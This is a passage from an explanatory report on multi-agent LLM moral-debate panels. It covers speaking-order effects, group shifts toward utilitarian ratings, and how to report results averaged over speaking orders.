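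If the agents gave their opening verdicts separately but had no tendency to keep them, the swing would be 17 points and would favour the *last* speaker. This is because the last speaker's opening verdict still stands while the other two revise theirs, but the first speaker's has been replaced by the time the others revise. In this model, independent answers therefore reduce the swing, but it nearly disappears only when agents also tend to keep those answers.

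GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdict in synchronous moral debates, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did. In the four-character version of the logic puzzles, the share of agents with a completely correct solution rose from 35% to 77%, so many of them must have abandoned their first answers. A good argument may have been harder to resist in the puzzles because agents can check a puzzle's solution, while an opinion question has no solution to check.

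Agents in the puzzles were less likely to leave a mistaken majority. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started in one, it ended with the right answer only 3.6% of the time in one team. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 34.4% of the time. So even when agents first answer independently, the group's initial split can strongly affect their final answers.

Whether agents first answered independently probably explains much of the difference between these studies, though the models and subjects also differed. A direct test would run the same agents and moral cases through every speaking order twice, once with independent opening verdicts and once without. The synchronous and round-robin debates by Sachdeva and van Nuenen come closest, but the two formats also differed in how agents exchanged messages in later rounds.

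### The effect of having a discussion at all

Discussion can move a verdict in the same direction whatever the speaking order. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared models' solo judgments with their judgments in groups. It tested six models, each in pairs and trios of identical copies. The groups discussed a dilemma for six rounds, then each agent privately rated the proposed act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

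Agents rated harmful acts for the greater good as more acceptable in groups than alone. Overall, discussion raised the log-odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 0.31. If half of the solo ratings were above that point, about 58% of the group ratings would be. In "personal" dilemmas, where someone must directly harm one person to help others, the log-odds rose by 0.594, which would raise 50% to about 64%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch.

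In one published discussion, two agents considered a parent in an occupied country who must choose which of two children to hand over for fatal experiments, or lose both. The first agent rated making the choice 2 and the second rated it 3. Over the following turns, each found further reasons to be lenient, and their final private ratings were 7 and 6. Both finished well above where either had begun, so they had neither settled on the first speaker's view nor met in the middle.

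The average shifts of 8 and 14 points are about as large as the 9-point order effect on factual questions, although the shifts are in ratings and the order effect concerns which agent's answer won. The shift varied a lot between models. For Gemma 3 in personal dilemmas, it was large enough to raise 50% to 84%, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three. Keshmirian and colleagues repeated each trial three times but didn't vary the speaking order, so their results can't show how much of the shift depended on who went first.

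Comparing the six orders on the promise panel would miss a shift that occurred in all of them, so the designer also needs the agents' separate verdicts as a baseline. The direction of any shift is hard to predict, because leaving a friend with the bill for a van is very different from pushing someone to their death. Only the group prompt asked for consensus, so a fair baseline would keep the wording of the solo and group prompts as similar as possible.

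### What averaging over orders can hide

After running the panel in every order, a designer can average the results. This removes any advantage an agent gets from its seat, because every agent has occupied each seat equally often. In the first three-agent example, the average is 50%, the same as for simultaneous votes.

The average over speaking orders matches the result of separate votes only because the numbers are symmetrical. Suppose two agents would say "permissible" 80% of the time and the third 20%. Separate votes give "permissible" 70% of the time, but with *k* at four, the average over speaking orders is 68%. Averaging doesn't remove the agents' influence on one another in each run.

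Two very different panels can also have the same 50% average. One might reach "permissible" half the time in every order because the case is close and its agents favor neither verdict. Another might always reach "permissible" when the consequentialist speaks before the Kantian and always reach "wrong" when the order is reversed. Publishing only the average hides whether a panel needs more thought about the case, like the first, or a different procedure, like the second.

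It is therefore better to publish the average together with the rate for each order, the number of runs and the rate from separate votes. The designer can then check whether the more common verdict changes with the order. In the first example it does, since "permissible" wins most runs in three orders and "wrong" wins most in the other three. In the example with the badly bleeding stranger, "permissible" wins at least 93% of runs in every order, so the designer can report that verdict without worrying much about the order.

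Choosing an order at random for each case takes less computation but, as with a judge's reading order, any single verdict can still depend on the order chosen. The woman who broke her promise might get the order in which she is cleared in 68% of runs or the one in which she is cleared in 32%.
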